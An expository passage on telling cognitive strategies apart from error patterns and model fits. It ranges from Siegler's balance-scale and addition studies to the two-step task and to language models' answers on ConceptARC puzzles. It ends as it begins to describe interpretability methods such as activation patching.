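The two kinds of test overlap, because researchers can get a signature from an ordinary test if they record which wrong answer the subject gave. The New Caledonian crows' planning test counted successes, but a crow that followed past reward would have taken the stick every time, and one that picked at random would have spread its errors over all four wrong objects.

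### The balance scale

The clearest example of the method uses a task that Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder devised. A beam rests on a central support and has evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct rule is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the two products.

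Siegler proposed in 1976 that children use one of four rules. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe them along with an addition rule that later researchers proposed:

- **Rule I** compares only the number of weights.
- **Rule II** does the same, but compares distances if the numbers are equal.
- **Rule III** considers both, but guesses when one side has more weights and the other has more distance.
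- **The addition rule** deals with such conflicts by adding weights and distance on each side.
- **Rule IV** compares the products.

Siegler chose problem types on which his rules lead to different scores. In the examples below, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg from the centre.

| Type of problem | Left | Right | Result | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
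| Weight | 3 at 2 | 1 at 2 | Left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance | 2 at 1 | 2 at 3 | Right | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, more weights wins | 3 at 2 | 1 at 4 | Left | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Conflict, more distance wins | 4 at 1 | 2 at 3 | Right | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Conflict, level | 4 at 1 | 2 at 2 | Level | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III has realised that distance matters even when the weights differ. Yet her score on the third type of problem falls from 100 to 33 per cent, and if she adopts the addition rule it falls to zero. Her total score doesn't show which rule she uses, because with equal numbers of the five types, Rules II and III both give 60 per cent, while Rule I and the addition rule both give 40.

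The specific wrong answer a child gives can also help show which rule the child is using. In the fourth problem, a child using Rule I says the beam will tip left, while a child using the addition rule says it will stay level, because 4 + 1 equals 2 + 3.

Siegler assigned each child to the rule that best matched the child's answers, allowing for a few deviations. Hofman and colleagues point out that this procedure includes no statistical test of how well the rules fit and can miss any rule that nobody thought to include. The answer format can also hide errors. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked 40 children what each arm would do, instead of offering the usual three choices. Nine of the 20 four- and five-year-olds predicted something impossible at least once, most often that both arms would go down, but none of the 20 nine-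 and ten-year-olds did. In the usual format, some of those younger children would have looked like users of a simple rule about weights, even though they had not grasped that the beam is rigid.

A child might also combine weight and distance instead of following a distinct rule. Suppose she counts three points for each extra weight and one for each extra peg of distance. If the left side has 4 weights on peg 1 and the right has 2 on peg 3, the left gets 6 points and the right gets 2, so she wrongly says "left". If the left has 3 weights on peg 1 and the right has 2 on peg 6, the left gets 3 points and the right gets 5, so she correctly says "right". Both problems are of the same type, and a child using Rule I or II would get both wrong. Someone who saw only her scores might think she had switched rules.

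Hofman and colleagues compared statistical models of these possibilities on two data sets. For 779 children who took a paper test, the best model sorted children into classes and treated all problems of one type as equally hard, as distinct rules predict. For 808 children who played an online game with a time limit, feedback and rewards, the best model also sorted children into classes, but allowed their answers to depend on the difference between the two products. The setting may have changed how children solved the problems, but the online group also had fewer older children. Schapiro built a neural network whose gradual changes account for nearly all of the evidence that children move from Rule I to Rule II, although a few children changed more abruptly than the network did.

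Adults who do not know the rule also combine methods. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well asked 22 university students to predict what a balance beam would do and to explain each prediction. Before they found the correct rule, the students commonly reasoned from particular earlier problems. They also used numerical rules that worked only in some cases, so neither memory nor rules alone can explain their predictions.

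### Several ways to add

Assigning each child a single rule assumes that the child has only one. Siegler's later work on addition shows that this assumption can be badly wrong even when a single-strategy model fits the data well.

For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that children in the first two years of school add by counting up from the larger number. To add 3 and 6, a child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". The time she takes should therefore rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America confirmed that it did. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, found the same line when he averaged all his trials. But he also asked the children how they solved each problem. They described five methods, most children used at least three, and they said they counted up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of trials.

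Average solution times can still rise in a straight line when a child varies her methods this much. Suppose counting up takes one second per count, and every other method takes four seconds whatever the numbers are. If she counts up on 36 per cent of trials for every problem, her average time rises by 0.36 seconds for each extra unit in the smaller number.

To check the children's reports, Siegler sorted the trials by the method each child had reported and analysed the solution times again. When children said they had counted up, the smaller number accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in their times, more than in the earlier studies. For every other method, it accounted for less than 40 per cent. The reports therefore predicted solution times, which the children had no reason to fake, and together the two support a mixture much more strongly than either could alone.

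Siegler and Campbell also note that a child may use one strategy and then a different one a few minutes later. Siegler came to think of development as a series of overlapping waves, in which a child has several strategies available at any age and the chance of using each one changes over time. On this view, a child's progress can consist largely of using a good strategy more often.

### Failing on the same items

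When researchers cannot predict which errors a strategy should produce, they can still check whether two subjects fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency and measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

Two subjects agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the proportion of items on which they should agree is

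$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa compares this with the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68 per cent. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80 per cent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

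Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with neural networks that recognise objects. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was no higher between a person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The kappa between the two networks was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the networks were very likely using different strategies.

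A high kappa does not establish that two subjects share a strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two computer programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same output. Items that are hard for everyone can also raise kappa. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both systems always get them right, and each system has a 60 per cent chance on the rest. Both still average 80 per cent. If their errors on the hard questions are independent, they agree on 76 per cent of all questions, and kappa is 0.25 even if their strategies have nothing in common.

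A low kappa also needs careful interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues write that a kappa of zero implies different strategies, but this is true only if the errors are systematic. Two bookkeepers who add the same way but make random slips will have a kappa of about zero, because their slips fall in different places. The agreement between people helps rule out random slips as the explanation for the networks, since it shows that the pictures produced systematic errors in human viewers. Researchers can test a language model twice and use its agreement with itself as a standard. A model that picks a strategy afresh on each attempt will not agree with itself very well.

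Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each subject gave. On the fourth balance problem, a child using Rule I says "left" and a child using the addition rule says "level", but kappa counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. Kappa is therefore better for detecting whether there is a difference to explain than for identifying the strategies behind it.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

If a subject can reach the right answer by an unexpected route, its errors are only part of the evidence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such routes by asking AI models to state the rule behind each answer.

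The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models have since replaced all three. In the main version, the models received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

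The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups. Intended rules captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. Unintended rules fitted all the examples but relied on something else. Wrong rules did not fit the examples. Claude gave an unintended rule for a puzzle in which the solver had to give the colour in the middle of a row. It proposed finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This fitted every example and led to the right answer, but it has nothing to do with the middle of the row.

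The table gives the results for correct answers when the models could also run code. The data on people come from an earlier study, in which participants saw the puzzles as pictures.

| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
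| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

On the abstract reasoning puzzles, o3 was about as accurate as people, but about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was 7 per cent, or 9 per cent if we leave out the human rules that nobody could classify. o3 solved 55 per cent of the puzzles with the intended rule. People did so on at least 54 per cent, and on about 67 per cent if their unclassified rules were like the others. So people were probably better at finding the intended rule, but missing data make it hard to say by how much.

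When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 solved 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, and Gemini solved 6 per cent but stated it for 24 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could fail a puzzle they had understood.

An unintended rule is not necessarily lean. Sorting numbers and taking the second smallest is an abstract procedure that would work on any numbers. It is the wrong abstraction only because the designers assigned numbers to colours arbitrarily and the models could not see the colours. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they received the grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this. Their results are good evidence that high scores can come from rules that would fail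 on slightly different puzzles, but weaker evidence that people and models reason differently.

The models did seem to mix rules. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, without code. The overall share of each kind of rule was stable, but only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles got the same kind of rule on all three attempts. Any two of o3's attempts at a puzzle matched in kind 68 per cent of the time. They would have matched about 47 per cent of the time if o3 had picked a kind of rule at random on each attempt, with the same overall shares, and every time if the puzzle alone had determined the kind of rule.

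The kind of rule therefore depended partly on the puzzle and partly on the attempt, which looks like a mixture across both items and repeated trials. Some of the variation may come from the researchers' judgements, since two people classifying the same rule agreed only about 85 per cent of the time, but two attempts by o3 agreed much less often.

More test grids per puzzle would make an unintended rule easier to detect. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates such puzzles and produced 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. The most accurate of the open-weight models they tested solved 63 per cent of the grids, but no model solved all ten for as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles. If each grid had independently had a 63 per cent chance of being solved, a model would have solved all ten for only about 1 per cent of puzzles. The successes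 were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles.

A model that misses one grid in ten may still have the right rule, because rare slips add up over ten grids. The failures point to an unintended rule if they fall on the grids where that rule and the intended one give different results.

### Too few errors, and errors of format

More accurate models leave fewer errors to study. Suppose two models each get 98 of 100 questions right. If they fail on different questions, kappa is about −0.02, but if they share one failure, it is 0.49. One question can therefore change whether the models look unrelated or very similar. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues say that both subjects' accuracy should be neither perfect nor at chance. For strong models, that means writing harder questions or asking many more.

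Some errors also have nothing to do with the problem. Beger and colleagues at first counted a grid as wrong if the model did not write it in the requested format. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60 per cent without code, but 73 per cent when they also accepted grids with extra brackets or different separators. o3's score at the same setting did not change. Anyone comparing the two models' errors under the first standard would have mistaken a formatting difference for one in reasoning. Yun and colleagues found, by retraining only the input layer of a small model, that the form of the input can also cause failures.

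The size of the answer can matter too. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80 per cent and people scored 61. On puzzles about removing stray marks, where the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid exactly, o3 scored 47 per cent and people scored 89. Copying a large grid may be harder for the model. But unintended rules were also unusually common on the stray-mark puzzles, so the low score probably has more than one cause.

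### Stated rules and used rules

The rule a model gives for its answer may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that the model produced, and for puzzles in number form it did so 92 to 98 per cent of the time. This shows that the stated rules were related to the answers, but it can't distinguish between two rules that produce the same grid. If Claude had found the middle colour by its position and then made up an explanation about the second smallest number, its stated rule would still have matched its answer.

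People can also misreport how they solved a problem. Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins watched four- and five-year-olds discover how to add by counting up from the larger number. Some of the children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers could catch the mistake because they had the children on video.

Siegler's use of solution times suggests a better check for models, which is to test a stated rule's predictions beyond the answer it came with. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile, and said to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works on all of the puzzle's test grids, because a shape with others on top has cells missing. On a new grid, the bottom shape could be nearly solid and a shape above it a thin outline, so the rule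 would pick the outline. If Claude still chose the bottom shape, the stated rule could not be its whole method.

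## When a single strategy looks like a mixture

A researcher who suspects a mixture usually wants to know how much each strategy contributes. The natural way to find out is to build a statistical model that contains both strategies and estimate the weight between them from the data. The main objection is that such a model can fit almost any data.

Part of the objection is that a model with a free weight can never fit worse than either single strategy, because it includes each as a special case, with a weight of 0 or 1. Statisticians know how to correct for that flexibility. A subject whose strategy is not in the model is harder to deal with. A paint-matching machine stocked only with red and blue will match a tin of pure violet pigment with some proportion of each. Similarly, a weight of 0.4 may mean only that the researcher left out the right strategy.

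Psychologists have argued this out most thoroughly over the two-step task, which many of them use to separate habit from goal-directed action.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had people choose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, and choosing one paid either a coin or nothing. The chances of a coin drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there was always something to learn.

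Rare transitions distinguish the strategies. Suppose a passenger takes the train to the coast, a fault on the line diverts it to the hills, and she has a wonderful day there. If she repeats whatever worked, she will take the same train next time, but if she plans, she will take the train that usually goes to the hills.

Repeating what worked is called model-free choice, and planning is called model-based choice. The "model" in both names is the subject's picture of where each option leads, not a statistical model or a language model. The table shows what each strategy makes more likely on the next trial.

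| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Rare transition, coin | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Common transition, no coin | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Rare transition, no coin | Other symbol | Same symbol |

A model-free learner responds only to the reward. For a planner, the effect of the reward depends on the transition (a statistical interaction).

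To estimate how much a person does of each, Daw and colleagues assumed that she calculates both values for every option and combines them. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes the combination as

$$Q(A) = w\,Q_{\text{MB}}(A) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}(A)$$

The model-free value, Q_MF, grows and shrinks with reward, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The model-based value, Q_MB, averages the best option on each screen by the chance of getting there. A further formula turns the difference between A and B into a probability of choosing A:

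$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(Q(A)-Q(B))}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. Suppose the best symbol on the pink screen is worth 0.4 and the best on the blue screen 0.7. Planning gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and B a value of 0.61. But recent choices of A led to some lucky diversions, so its model-free value is 0.60, against 0.45 for B. With β at 5, close to the typical value in the experiment, w makes a considerable difference to her choices.

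| w | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely model-free) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 56% |
| 1 (purely model-based) | 0.49 | 0.61 | 35% |

The formula uses both values in every choice, so it describes a blend. But someone who planned on some trials and followed reward on others could produce much the same pattern of staying and switching.

Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. The group showed both signatures, an effect of reward and an interaction between reward and transition, and seven people showed both reliably as individuals. The median w was 0.39, and half the estimates lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The full hybrid outperformed the other models even after a penalty for its additional parameters. Daw and colleagues estimated that it best described about 48 per cent of people, that pure model-free learning best described 18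 per cent, and that pure planning or simpler hybrids best described the rest.

They also found some support in brain activity. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to unexpected rewards, seemed to reflect both model-based and model-free value, and people with a higher w showed more of the model-based kind. But the correlation came from only 17 people. Later work also found flaws in this type of analysis and, after correcting them, found no model-free signal in that area.

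The view of people as hybrids became standard. Miranda and colleagues (2019) reported both influences in two rhesus monkeys, using far more data than earlier studies of people. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a version of the hybrid as the baseline for judging new models of human choice.

Planning doesn't bring more reward in the original task, because so much depends on luck. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* points out that people's choices look mixed all the same, which should have made researchers uneasy earlier. It also reports that people planned more in a new version where planning did bring more reward, as one would expect if they have two strategies and some sense of when each is worth using. The paper acknowledges that other features of the new version might have prompted the planning.

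### Learners that look like planners

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, ran simulated learners on the task and confirmed that planning earned no extra reward in the original version. A planner earned a coin on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8, compared with 50 for choosing at random. Few animals would plan without a larger benefit, so researchers were simplifying the task for them. Akam and colleagues examined one such version, in which each screen has a single option and the common transition occurs 80 per cent of the time. One screen gives a coin 80 per cent of the time and the other 20, and these probabilities swap occasionally. In this version, the planner earned a coin on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4.

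Unfortunately, the model-free learner also began to show the interaction that is supposed to identify planning, although it took no account of transitions whatsoever.

The cause is the model-free learner's existing preference. A planner stays with its symbol when a common transition leads to a coin or a rare one leads to no coin. The chance of one of these outcomes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 80 per cent, after the learner picks the better symbol, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 20 per cent, after it picks the worse one. The learner tends to pick the better symbol when its preference is strong and the worse one when its preference is weak. So on most of the trials after which a planner would stay, the learner already had a strong preference, and it stays too.

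Akam and colleagues removed the false sign of planning by including in the analysis whether each choice had been the better one. In the original task the effect is tiny, and they do not think it undermines the human studies. But it shows that a sensible-looking change of design can easily alter what a pattern means, as *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also demonstrates.

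Other learners are harder to detect. An animal might treat the end of one trial as a cue for the next, choosing A after a coin on the pink screen or no coin on the blue screen, and B after a coin on the blue screen or no coin on the pink screen. These four responses match the planner's column in the table exactly, so the corrected analysis still classes the animal as a planner. But it can learn them from reward alone, as it might learn to press a lever when a light comes on, without ever thinking about where A leads.

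Earlier trials help distinguish the cue follower from a planner. The cue follower's choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choice also reflects earlier trials, whose influence fades gradually. Akam and colleagues then described a learner that even this check can't distinguish from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives better rewards, and makes a fixed choice for each screen it might favor. It earned about as much as the planner and behaved almost identically. Calling this learner lean would be odd, since it infers something hidden from a series of outcomes, but it never considers what its choice will lead to.

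The worry is greatest for animals. People in the human studies were told how the transitions worked, and Akam and colleagues accept that the evidence for planning in such people is strong. The cue rule also produces only a weak interaction in the original task. Heavily trained monkeys have had ample chance to learn cues, so the fact that both influences persist in them does not by itself rule out the cue rule.

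A change of design can help distinguish planning from a fixed rule that resembles it. In the mouse experiments of *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A rule such as "after a coin on the pink screen, choose A" stops working once A usually leads to the blue screen, whereas a planner only has to update its picture of the task. The swaps also make the task harder. When Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave a version with such swaps to 42 people in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, it proved too complex for most.

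### Planners that look like hybrids

The opposite mistake is to see a second strategy in someone who only plans. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across it by accident. They had built a two-step task to study habits, and they recall in an essay that some of their results showed negative effects of reward that neither planning nor habit could explain.

Those negative effects also answer the crudest form of the objection, because they show that the hybrid model can fail. A model-free learner is more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, and a planner's responses to common and rare transitions cancel out on average. Combining the two with any value of w between 0 and 1 therefore can't produce the overall tendency found here, which was to abandon a choice that had just been rewarded.

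Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story with a reason for every event. In one version, the player chooses between magic carpets that fly to two mountains, and strong winds sometimes force a carpet to land on the wrong mountain. Another version used spaceships. The probabilities were the same as in the original task.

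Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, compares the fitted weights with those from two earlier studies that used abstract symbols.

| Version | People | Median w | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract task | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Later abstract task | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpets | 45 in both story versions together | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
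| Spaceships | (included above) | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The interaction that marks planning was also about six times as large in the story versions as in the later abstract task. If w cannot exceed 1, errors in estimating it for a perfect planner can only lower the estimate, so a median w of 0.76 does not mean that a quarter of the remaining influence was model-free.

Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with wrong ideas about the task to show how a misunderstanding could look like a second strategy. One believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned much more from outcomes after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2), much as a person might dismiss a diverted flight as a fluke. Neither had any model-free component, yet the standard analyses classified both as hybrids.

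Suppose the planner who dismisses flukes finds one option on each screen, currently worth 0.5, and a coin is worth 1. After a common transition, a coin raises the option's value by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The symbol she chose leads there 40 percentage points more often than the other symbol, so her preference for the chosen symbol rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After a rare transition, a coin raises the option's value by only 0.1, and her preference for the chosen symbol falls by 0.04 because the other symbol leads there more often. With equal learning rates, the two changes would cancel. Here they average +0.06, so a coin seems to make her repeat her choice regardless of how she got it, as it would for a model-free learner.

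The spaceship data can also help distinguish a mistaken theory of the task from habit, because the first stage could present the same choice through different displays. If reward merely strengthens a learner's response to one display, it should not affect the response to another. Someone with a mistaken theory of the spaceships, however, should apply it across displays. The remaining effect of reward was about the same whether or not the display had changed, which favours the mistaken-theory explanation.

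Their 2020 paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, states its conclusion in its title. Two sets of results suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

When 59 students in Madrid heard the magic-carpet story, their choices again looked like a mixture, with a fitted weight about 0.25 lower than in the original carpet group. Excluding students who had failed any question about the instructions made no real difference. The researchers had preregistered their plan and expected pure planning, so they were unlikely to have been looking for this result. In another group, the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen, which makes it easier to form a habit of pressing a particular key. The effect of reward was larger in this group, but the increase was significant only on a one-tailed test.

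Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues at first gave participants a task without explaining it. Participants saw four circles on a screen, pressed arrow keys and sometimes won a coin. Among 67 healthy volunteers, reward strongly affected choices from the start, but transitions had no detectable influence in the first 300 trials. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed reliable signs of planning. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of those who had not, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not hear the explanation.

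They also tested the muddle hypothesis by fitting three kinds of planner with incorrect beliefs. All three fitted worse than the usual models. This doesn't rule out a fourth kind of muddle, but people who know nothing about a task and simply repeat what was rewarded are not obviously planning with a wrong theory. But in the first session, people pressed the next key faster after common transitions than after rare ones (399 against 514 milliseconds), so they had learned where their choices led before they used that knowledge to choose.

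*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that people can shift between the two. The environment people practiced in affected how model-based they were in a later test that was the same for everyone.

People probably do have both strategies, but w seems to be a poor measure of how much they use each. It rises when participants get a better explanation of the task, so in the abstract versions it must partly have measured comprehension. The process-dissociation estimates of belief and logic have much the same weakness, because their accuracy depends on their assumptions.

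### The same problem in language models

A language model can misunderstand a task too. Suppose a researcher asks which of two dates comes first, writing the day before the month, and the model reads the month first whenever it can. For 25/12 and 14/02 only one reading is possible, and it answers correctly. For 03/04 and 05/06 both readings give the same order, so it is right again. For 03/04 and 02/05 it is wrong. The model follows one consistent procedure but misunderstands the question. Because it always succeeds on some items and always fails on others, its mediocre score can look like a mixture of reasoning on the first kind and guessing on the second. Adding "day first" to the prompt would clear up the misunderstanding, as the magic carpets did.

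Formatting problems can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, lost marks on the grid puzzles because of extra brackets. If only some items require an awkward format, the model will seem to have a weaker strategy for those items. Ying and colleagues cite Hu and Frank's finding that incidental task demands can mask what a model can do. They also cite Hu and Levy, who showed that asking a model for a judgement is not the same as measuring the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A researcher who used one method for half the items and the other for the rest might mistake the difference between methods for a mixture of strategies.

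Sampling at a temperature above zero adds noise. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 70 per cent will give some other answer three times in ten. If only two answers are possible, these errors will all match the answer that a rival strategy would produce.

Researchers have given the two-step task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded that GPT-3, an early large model, relied on deliberate, model-based choice. In *CogBench* (2024), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues included the task among seven experiments on 35 models, which are now several generations old. The models received the task as text, with their earlier choices and outcomes added to the prompt. GPT-4 scored as significantly more model-based than people, and larger models were generally more model-based than smaller ones.

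The temperature was zero, so sampling noise cannot explain these scores, but the cue rule might. A model with a record of past trials in its prompt could learn "coin on planet X, so choose spaceship A" from the record alone, and would score as a planner. Work on a much simpler network has already shown that we cannot tell from the pattern how it arose. *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes a 2016 network, trained with a purely model-free algorithm, whose choices showed the interaction that neuroscientists conventionally take as a sign of planning.

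Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that language models' behavior became more model-based after a "step back" prompt, which asks a model to consider the general principles of a problem before answering. The prompt may have encouraged planning, or it may have helped the models understand the task better, as the people with the carpets did, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

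More recent work mostly asks whether a language model can predict what people do in the task. The best-known example is Centaur, which its creators trained on records of many psychological experiments. They reported that it still predicted choices well when they changed the cover story. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the two-step task to dispute their conclusions from its behaviour and from comparisons with brain scans. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes a useful control for such claims, which is to remove the experiment's instructions or mask its content. A model that predicts people equally well without the instructions cannot owe its success to understanding them. The same control would also be useful when the language model is the subject. If its w stays the same without any description of the planets, it has probably learned from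 the sequence of outcomes.

### Telling one strategy from two

Mixtures can still be tested, but a good fit and a weight between 0 and 1 are not enough to show that one exists. A researcher also has to compare the mixture fairly with the single strategies.

The hybrid's rivals should include single strategies that make mistakes, because nobody doubts that subjects make mistakes. A common way to run the comparison is the Bayesian information criterion:

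$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the subject's actual choices, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of choices. A lower score is better. With 201 choices, each additional parameter adds ln 201, or 5.3 points, so it has to make the data more than 14 times as probable to lower the score. This penalty accounts for the hybrid's flexibility, but not for strategies left out of the comparison, which is why Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues were right to include muddled planners in theirs.

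Noise and a second strategy are much easier to tell apart when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a language model gives the rule's answer to 70 per cent of questions with four options, and one of the wrong options is the answer similarity suggests. If the model follows the rule and slips at random, each wrong option should get about 10 per cent. If it follows similarity on the remaining questions, the similarity answer should get 30 per cent.

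Researchers can use simulated subjects to check whether the analysis can be trusted. In parameter recovery, a researcher simulates subjects with a known w, fits the model to their choices, and checks that the fit returns the same w. If simulated pure planners produce a median of 0.8, a median of 0.8 in a real group is not evidence of a mixture. In model recovery, the researcher simulates each strategy and checks that the model comparison picks the right one. Akam and colleagues did this with five kinds of learner, and the strategy that produced each learner's data also fitted it best, even for the planner and the state tracker that looked so alike. But recovery only tests the strategies on the researcher's list. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated planners, which had a mistaken model of the task, were classified as hybrids because the list did not include their strategy.

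It also helps to simulate the fitted model and compare its behaviour with the subject's in more detail than the fit required, because a mismatch is often the first sign of a strategy missing from the model. When Feher da Silva and Hare looked at the influence of the previous four trials, the best-fitting hybrids did not reproduce what people had done.

Testing on new items is a further check, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in one data set that don't recur in the next. This check matters more as models become more complex. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of the hybrid in which w changes from trial to trial, with additional terms for how unpredictable the rewards have been and how tired the person seems. Such a model could fit nearly any drift in behaviour. Its developers therefore settled its form before testing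 it on held-out participants, though they still adjusted its parameters to each new person. A stricter test would estimate w from some items and then predict the answers to others without any adjustment, preferably using items for which the strategies predict different answers.

Finally, researchers should name the strategies before they see the results, because afterwards someone can always find two that together match what a subject did. Researchers can still propose better strategies later, and the cue follower and the muddled planner were both good ideas that came later. But a strategy suggested by one set of answers needs support from a different set.

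## Evidence from inside language models

Two strategies can produce almost identical choices, as the planner and the state tracker did in the simulated two-step task. Researchers who study animals may then have no further way to tell the strategies apart. In a language model, researchers can record every number the network computes while producing an answer, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. They can also alter one unit for a single word and then restore it, whereas a brain injury in a rat is crude and permanent.

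Evidence from inside a model could help most where behaviour fits several explanations, as is often the case with a score of 70 per cent or a choice between only two options. If a model has two strategies, researchers should be able to find both inside it and disable one while the other keeps working.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Besides attention heads, each layer has neurons, small units that respond more or less strongly to their input. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the main ways of studying these parts.

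In probing, researchers train a small separate program to predict something, such as the answer to a sum, from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and observe the effect. In activation patching, they might run the model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", then repeat the first run with one part's activity copied from the second. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part helps to determine the answer. In ablation, they replace a part's activity with zero or with its average and see what the model can no longer do.

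To find out whether a group of parts is enough for a task, researchers ablate everything else and calculate the group's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{group}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{whole}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

S is the network's score for the correct answer, relative to its highest score for any answer. The three versions of S are for the group alone, a network with everything ablated, and the whole network. A faithfulness of 0.96 means the group preserves 96 per cent of the network's preference for correct answers, not that it gets 96 per cent of problems right.

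### Following 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the neurons from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how these features influenced each other. They then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

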